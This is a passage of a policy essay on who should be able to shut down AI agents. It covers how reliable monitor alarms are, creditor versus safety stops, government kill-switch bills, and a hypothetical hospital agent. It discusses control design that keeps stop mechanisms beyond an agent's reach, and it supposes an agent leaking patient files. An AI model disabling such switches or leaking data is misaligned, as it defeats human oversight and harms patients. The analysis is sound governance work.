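Stopping one flagged agent can look sensible even when a policy of stopping every flagged agent is not. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 agents, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor always catches the dangerous agent but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so each alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being right, which is below even the 1% threshold. Stopping every flagged agent would cost about $10 million in needless stops to prevent $1 million of harm.

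*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for AI-controlled robots, calculates a break-even false-alarm rate, above which it is better never to intervene. At that rate, the time saved by ending failing attempts early equals the time lost when false alarms interrupt attempts that would have succeeded, including the time for the reset and the new attempt.

The value of a stop also depends on what happens next. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that restarting agents when a 90% accurate monitor flags them can lower their success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how likely the new attempt is to succeed.

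For example, suppose 50 of 100 attempts would succeed if left alone. The monitor flags 45 of the 50 failures and 5 of the successes, and all 50 flagged attempts are restarted. The total number of successes falls from 50 to 45 if none of the restarted attempts works, but rises to 85 if 40 of them do.

Jain and Vedam also studied 194 runs of a coding agent on 19 software problems. Restarting appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. Restarting lowered another model's success rate by 42.29 points. These monitors predict whether an agent will fail at a task, not whether it will hurt someone, so the figures don't measure how often stopping an agent for danger would be right. But they show that a provider can't justify an automatic stop by citing its monitor's accuracy.

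Frequent alarms can also make people miss a real one. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed a high-pressure alarm to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

### Which lessons carry over

Most of the protections for borrowers also make sense when a provider stops an agent over an unpaid bill. The provider can check that the money is owed, give notice, name someone who can handle a dispute and restore the service promptly after payment. It can also compensate a customer it cuts off by mistake. The notice period is harder to copy, because the 45 days Virginia requires for installed software would let a customer with a busy agent run up a large bill, though a deposit could cover some of it.

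Designers of emergency stops for dangerous AI agents can learn more from how lenders control the switch than from how they treat late payers. The Austin attack is a reason to check who is sending a command and to require a second person's approval before stopping many customers at once. The delay before a parked car receives its command is a reason to confirm that an agent has stopped. Advance notice of a stop could do harm if it gave an intruder time to finish. An emergency restart like the 24-hour one for drivers could also do harm, because the deployer of a dangerous agent could use it to keep the agent running. A deployer whose agent was wrongly stopped still needs a quick way to get it back, but someone other than the deployer has to check that the agent is safe.

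Some of the evidence from lenders doesn't help with either kind of stop. The Ugandan trial measured how households respond to losing their light, which is a poor guide to how a company would respond to losing an AI service. India's 30- and 60-day limits suit phone loans repaid over several months. Because a lender can usually wait without anyone getting hurt, the lending record consists almost entirely of stops that should not have happened, and contains very little about the harm caused by failing to stop a machine. Aviation and the railways are better sources of evidence on that harm.

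## Who should hold shutdown authority over AI agents

The party that should be able to shut down an AI agent for non-payment may not be the right one to shut it down when it is dangerous. A creditor knows to the day when a payment is late, but not what the agent is doing. Someone whose files the agent is deleting may notice the danger first, but usually has no way to stop the agent.

### Seven possible holders

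The speeds in this table are rough and assume that someone is on duty.

| Holder | What it can see | How fast it can act | What it gains from a stop | What it loses from a wrong one | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The agent's actions, but not the model's workings | Minutes | Less liability for harm | Its own work stops | Courts and regulators |
| Model provider | Requests and answers, but not their effects | Minutes | Payment, or less bad publicity | Fees and some reputation | Courts and public authorities |
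| Cloud host | Computing use and traffic | Minutes | Payment | Fees | Courts and public authorities |
| Creditor or lessor | Missed payments | Minutes, or weeks if it must give notice | Repayment | Little, unless it must pay compensation | Courts |
| Public authority | What companies and victims report | Hours to days | Public safety and political credit | Little directly | Courts and the legislature |
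| Independent evaluator | The model and its tests, if it has access | It can warn but has no switch | Reputation, if the warning was right | Reputation and future access | The company, unless the law protects it |
| People the agent is harming | The harm to themselves | At once on their own systems, otherwise slowly | An end to the harm | Little | Whoever holds the switch |

Deployers often notice trouble first. According to Perez, banks, hospitals and airlines encounter AI-related incidents before the model's provider does. A needless stop also hurts the deployer directly, so it has good reason to be careful about stopping an agent. But it may be slow to stop a useful agent that is harming only outsiders.

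The provider knows most about the model because it designs the tests and interprets the results. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what the provider tells them, and the provider profits from keeping the model running.

A cloud host can shut down a program without understanding it, so it is useful for carrying out someone else's decision. But it is a poor judge of danger, because a busy scheduling agent may look the same from the outside as a busy intruder. A creditor or lessor is an even worse judge. A bank with a claim on the servers would know as little about an emergency as Mary Bolender's lender knew about her daughter's asthma. Creditors and lessors should have no authority to stop an agent on safety grounds, only a duty to pass on any warning they receive.

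A public authority can consider harm to strangers, but it often learns about that harm late. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours starting in January 2027. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An authority is therefore better suited to hazards that last for days, such as a flaw in a model that thousands of deployers use.

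An evaluator working inside an AI company might spot such a flaw earlier, but someone still has to act on its warning. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found this weakness in a proposed US framework for mandatory government testing before release. Under that framework, the evaluator could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

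People being harmed by an agent have the strongest claim to be heard but the least power to stop it. Hugging Face could block OpenAI's agents on its own systems, but a patient whose hospital records are being leaked by an agent cannot block it. Under the EU AI Act, a person can complain to an authority, which only has to take the complaint "into account". Letting anyone use the switch would invite abuse. It would be safer to let anyone with credible evidence of serious harm demand that a switch-holder examine the evidence and reply within a fixed time.

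### Leaving it to developers

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence largely leaves safety to the companies that build the models. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. According to Perez, it recommends four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. It does not mention halting an AI system.

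In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that good practice at one company can spread to others. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. Amodei also wants legislation, so the argument is for companies to act early, not for leaving them unregulated.

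Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all when a few companies are racing for customers and investors. Anthropic's conduct gives the question some force. In November, it promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to improve later ones. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

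A developer can reply that it can act while Congress is still debating. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a developer will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. But no customer was using the delayed model, so it is weak evidence that a developer would cut off a large customer whose agent was harming someone else.

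### Government emergency orders

The AI Kill Switch Act, still a U.S. House bill, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a stop, and to report each order to Congress. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, also includes an emergency authority, independent audits and incident reports, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

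A government could use shutdown authority to punish a company it dislikes. LawAI, a legal research group, objects to stops that rely on legally questionable powers designed for other purposes and give the company no due process. This is a strong criticism of the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but it also supports passing a proper statute, which LawAI wants as soon as possible.

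In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested limits for such a statute. The government could block a model only for unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. It would have to consider a third party's assessment, and the law would guard against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

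The list of risks would not have prevented the June order, which was about cybersecurity. The outside assessment might have prevented or at least narrowed it, because Anthropic later found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. But the assessment takes time, so in a real emergency the government would need to order the stop first and obtain the assessment within days.

### Deployer control and a second supplier

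In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the organisation using the AI to decide how to use it. A deployer with a replacement ready has less to fear from a provider's veto, whether the reason is an unpaid bill or a matter of principle.

Deployers cannot inspect the models they rent, and a deployer that disagrees with a safety stop could move its agent to a less careful provider.

Perez's proposals would partly solve the first problem. Deployers of high-risk systems could see how the provider had tested them. They would report a serious incident to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the EU AI Act now requires them to tell the provider first. If a deployer had credible evidence that a system should stop, the authority would have to evaluate that evidence and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

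Before running an agent that came from another provider, a new provider could ask whether anyone had shut it down as dangerous in the past year. If so, the new provider could refuse to run it until an independent reviewer had cleared it. Shutdowns over billing disputes should not count, because the first provider could use the record of one to keep a customer from leaving.

### Perez's plan for several switch-holders

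Perez doubts that one kill switch can control an agent whose parts belong to different companies. Each party that controls a part, from the model to the power supply, would therefore have to keep a working way to stop it, and do so when ordered. Before the agent started work, the parties would agree on a plan for stopping it.

More switches also give an impostor more chances to misuse one. Under the plan, whoever receives a command would have to check who sent it and whether that person was authorized to order that particular stop. The checks and the stop mechanism would be out of the agent's reach, so it could neither decide whether to obey nor disable the switch.

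Perez would also let the agency overseeing an AI system send emergency orders to cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. It could do this only when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. An order would:

- identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
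- set conditions for restarting and name who could certify that the agent met them.

Anyone affected could ask for a prompt review. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its orders.

Such orders depend on sound evidence. Perez wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and test methods, challenge a company's findings and get answers from the authority. Existing schemes do not go this far. An EU panel of scientists can warn about a general-purpose model but cannot by itself compel access to it. Connecticut plans to approve up to five organisations to verify AI models in a trial from 2027 to 2030, but companies can decline to take part. Perez does not settle who would check the evaluators.

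The last part of the plan assumes that some stops will fail. Machines controlled by agents would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without the AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or keeping the water running. Some actions would become irreversible only after a delay, so that a person could still cancel a bank transfer or recover a deleted file. Institutions would keep copies of essential records where the agent could not alter them.

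When many people can stop something, each may leave it to the others. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

Relying on companies to cooperate voluntarily has a similar weakness. Containing the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, required antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers to work together. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

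Perez proposes making the duties binding and agreeing on the plan in advance. The plan should also name one party to act first and set a deadline after which the next party must act. This would be a lot of work for a small shop's booking agent, for which a standard plan from the provider would be enough. A hospital should test its own plan.

### Amodei's plan to block risky training

Amodei's November 2026 plan concerns a different power, which the government would use mostly before anyone relied on a model. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, these companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access, much as supervisors work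 inside banks.

Developers would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one. Thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept pace with their abilities. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

Blocking a training run doesn't interrupt hospitals or food deliveries. A mistaken block mainly harms the developer, although others may have to wait longer for a useful model. There is also usually time for a hearing. But the power to block training can't stop an agent that is already deleting records. Perez makes the same objection to proposals for slowing AI development, which don't settle who may step in when a deployed system causes harm.

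Amodei's earlier essay came closer to an answer, because it would let the government reverse a model's release as well as block it. Withdrawing a model stops every agent that depends on it, so a withdrawal would need the same safeguards as an emergency stop. It would also be far too broad a response to one faulty agent. A leak of patient records, meanwhile, might not fall under any of Amodei's four risks.

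Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the car has to stop. He had taken Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to about 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer.

Amodei replies that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That risk is a reason not to pause alone, but it does not show that a 14-day wait is enough. Amodei calls the wait only a small first step, and safety and security staff can use the new model during it.

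### One rule for debts and another for danger

Most of the disagreement is about who should be able to stop a dangerous agent, since nobody proposes that Homeland Security should shut agents down over unpaid bills. A law could therefore set separate rules for non-payment and danger. Only the company owed the money could stop an agent for non-payment. The deployer and the provider could each stop it for danger, and a public authority could order either of them, or the cloud host, to do so.

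The periods below are suggestions. They suit a business customer that depends heavily on its agent.

| | Stop for non-payment | Stop for danger |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | An overdue sum that the customer does not genuinely dispute | Evidence that the agent is causing serious harm or may soon do so |
| Notice | 30 days, stating the sum and naming a person to contact | As early as is safe, even if that is after the stop |
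| Partial limits | Less important functions stop first | The narrowest block that would prevent the harm |
| Safe handover | Time to finish jobs, export data and change supplier | A named person takes over unfinished jobs |
| Logs | The invoice, payments, warnings and command | The evidence, decision, command and proof that the agent stopped |
| Review | Before the stop | Within days after the stop |
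| Restoration | Within one hour of payment | When an independent reviewer confirms that the agent is safe |
| Compensation | For every wrongful stop | If the holder lacked evidence or stopped more than it needed to |
| Loss of authority | When the customer pays or the holder sells the debt | When the stop expires without renewal |

A customer could invent a dispute to keep using a service without paying. To prevent that, the law could require the customer to pay the disputed amount into a neutral account during the notice period. The provider would know the money was there, and the customer could keep working while someone decided who was right.

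Compensation rules should be stricter for mistaken shutdowns over debts than for mistaken shutdowns over danger. A provider can check its accounts before acting on a debt, but having to pay for every mistaken safety shutdown would make it slower to act on danger. Customers would then bear some losses from honest mistakes. Insurance could cover those losses, or the provider could at least refund its fees for the time the agent was off.

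A provider that repeatedly stops agents over debts that customers don't owe should need a court's permission before stopping another agent over debt. It should keep the power to stop dangerous agents, because removing that power would be riskier when it might be the only company able to act at 3 a.m. But an outsider should have to confirm each of these safety stops within hours.

### When the stated reason is false

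When shutdowns for danger and for nonpayment follow separate rules, a provider has an incentive to cite whichever reason is more convenient. If a stop for danger needs no notice, a provider that wants its money quickly can call a late payer's activity suspicious. A provider that finds its model leaking data might instead blame an overdue invoice to avoid reporting a safety incident.

Suppose a provider stops an agent on 4 May and gives a security alert as the reason. Its records show that the alert dates from 11 April and that nobody acted on it for three weeks. The customer missed a payment on 1 May, and on 3 May the collections department asked for the account to be closed. The provider turns the agent back on as soon as the money arrives, without checking whether the alert was real. Each fact might have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest the provider stopped the agent to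 collect a debt.

A provider might also present a safety shutdown as a response to nonpayment. To detect this, a reviewer would look for customers who stayed cut off after paying while engineers quietly repaired the model. Comparing customers helps detect both this and the reverse, in which a provider cites safety to collect a debt. If ten customers had the same safety alert and the provider stopped only the two that owed money, it should have to explain why.

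A provider may have both a safety reason and an unpaid debt as grounds for shutting down an agent. It should then state both and meet the conditions for each. That way, paying the debt does not by itself restart a dangerous agent, and a repaired agent does not stay off over a debt without notice.

The provider could alter its own logs, so it should send a copy to an independent record-keeper when it stops an agent. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nonpublic information that companies submit to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so a customer whose agent was stopped might never see the evidence. The customer should be able to see the evidence about its own agent, with other people's data removed.

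Government orders need the same kind of record. Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, points out that the tip behind the June order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. An investor would normally have a financial reason to keep quiet, so the source of the tip doesn't suggest that it was false. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Nothing public shows that the dispute influenced the order, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the order is unpublished.

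### A hospital's scheduling agent

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI agent to assign nurses to shifts, book operating theatres and arrange 400 outpatient appointments a day. The hospital pays $1,000 a day for the model and has also paid a $30,000 deposit, which a third party holds.

#### An unpaid invoice

The provider bills the hospital $31,000. The hospital pays $25,000, says the other $6,000 is for duplicate requests, and puts that amount into a neutral account. The provider then has no grounds to stop the agent. If it does so anyway, it must restore the service and compensate the hospital.

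If the hospital ignores the bill, the provider may give 30 days' notice. Another 30 days of service costs $30,000, which the deposit covers, so the provider can afford to wait while it pursues the original debt. During the notice period, the hospital can pay or arrange for another supplier.

After that, the provider may stop routine outpatient bookings but should keep theatre and nursing schedules running for another two weeks if the hospital pays for those days in advance. The cloud host should do nothing, because nobody owes it money. Once the hospital pays, the provider has an hour to restore everything.

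#### A suspected data leak

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. the provider's monitor shows a hospital's AI agent sending patient files to an unfamiliar address. The provider calls the hospital's security officer, who should immediately block the agent's outgoing messages and its access to patient files. The block doesn't affect the next day's surgery schedule and does little harm if the alarm is false, so the officer can act on a weak suspicion. If nobody answers within five minutes, the provider should suspend the agent, and hospital staff should work from an offline copy of the schedule.

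An independent reviewer then examines the logs. If the address belongs to a laboratory the hospital has just hired, the agent can resume, and the provider owes no compensation because the shutdown was a reasonable precaution. It might owe some if it could have blocked only the messages instead of shutting everything down. If the leak is real, the hospital must tell the affected patients, and the agent stays off until the reviewer confirms that the fault is fixed.

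#### A government order

Suppose an authority learns that attackers can take over any agent using this version of the model, and it orders the provider to withdraw that version for everyone. The provider must obey and warn the hospital, even if it can give only a few minutes' notice. The hospital has no veto, but it should be able to ask for a quick review or a safe exception.

The hospital could switch to an earlier version or another provider's model. A second supplier that resells the same model would not help, so the hospital should check before an emergency which model its backup supplier uses.

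If no backup works, staff schedule emergency operations and nursing shifts by hand and postpone routine appointments. The order lapses after seven days unless the authority shows that the danger remains. The provider refunds its fees for those days but owes nothing more for obeying. If a court later finds that the authority had no reasonable basis for the order, the government should pay the hospital's losses.

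#### The provider's bankruptcy

If the provider goes bankrupt while the hospital is fully paid up and the agent is doing no harm, nobody has grounds to stop the agent. The automatic stay should prevent lenders from disabling the provider's chips without the court's permission. But it doesn't oblige the provider to keep operating, and US bankruptcy law lets a company reject contracts it no longer wants if the court approves.

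The hospital therefore needs time to move its data and instructions to another supplier. Its $30,000 deposit could pay for 30 more days of service. This would work only if the provider could keep its servers running, which might require deposits from its other customers too.

The provider's bankruptcy could also leave the agent running with nobody watching it. If the provider has dismissed its night-time security staff, the court should require the provider to name someone else who can stop the agent when it poses a danger, perhaps the cloud host acting on the hospital's instructions. If no one can do this, the hospital should stop using the agent at night. When another company buys the business, it may collect only the debts it has bought, and the old provider's staff should lose their logins the same day.
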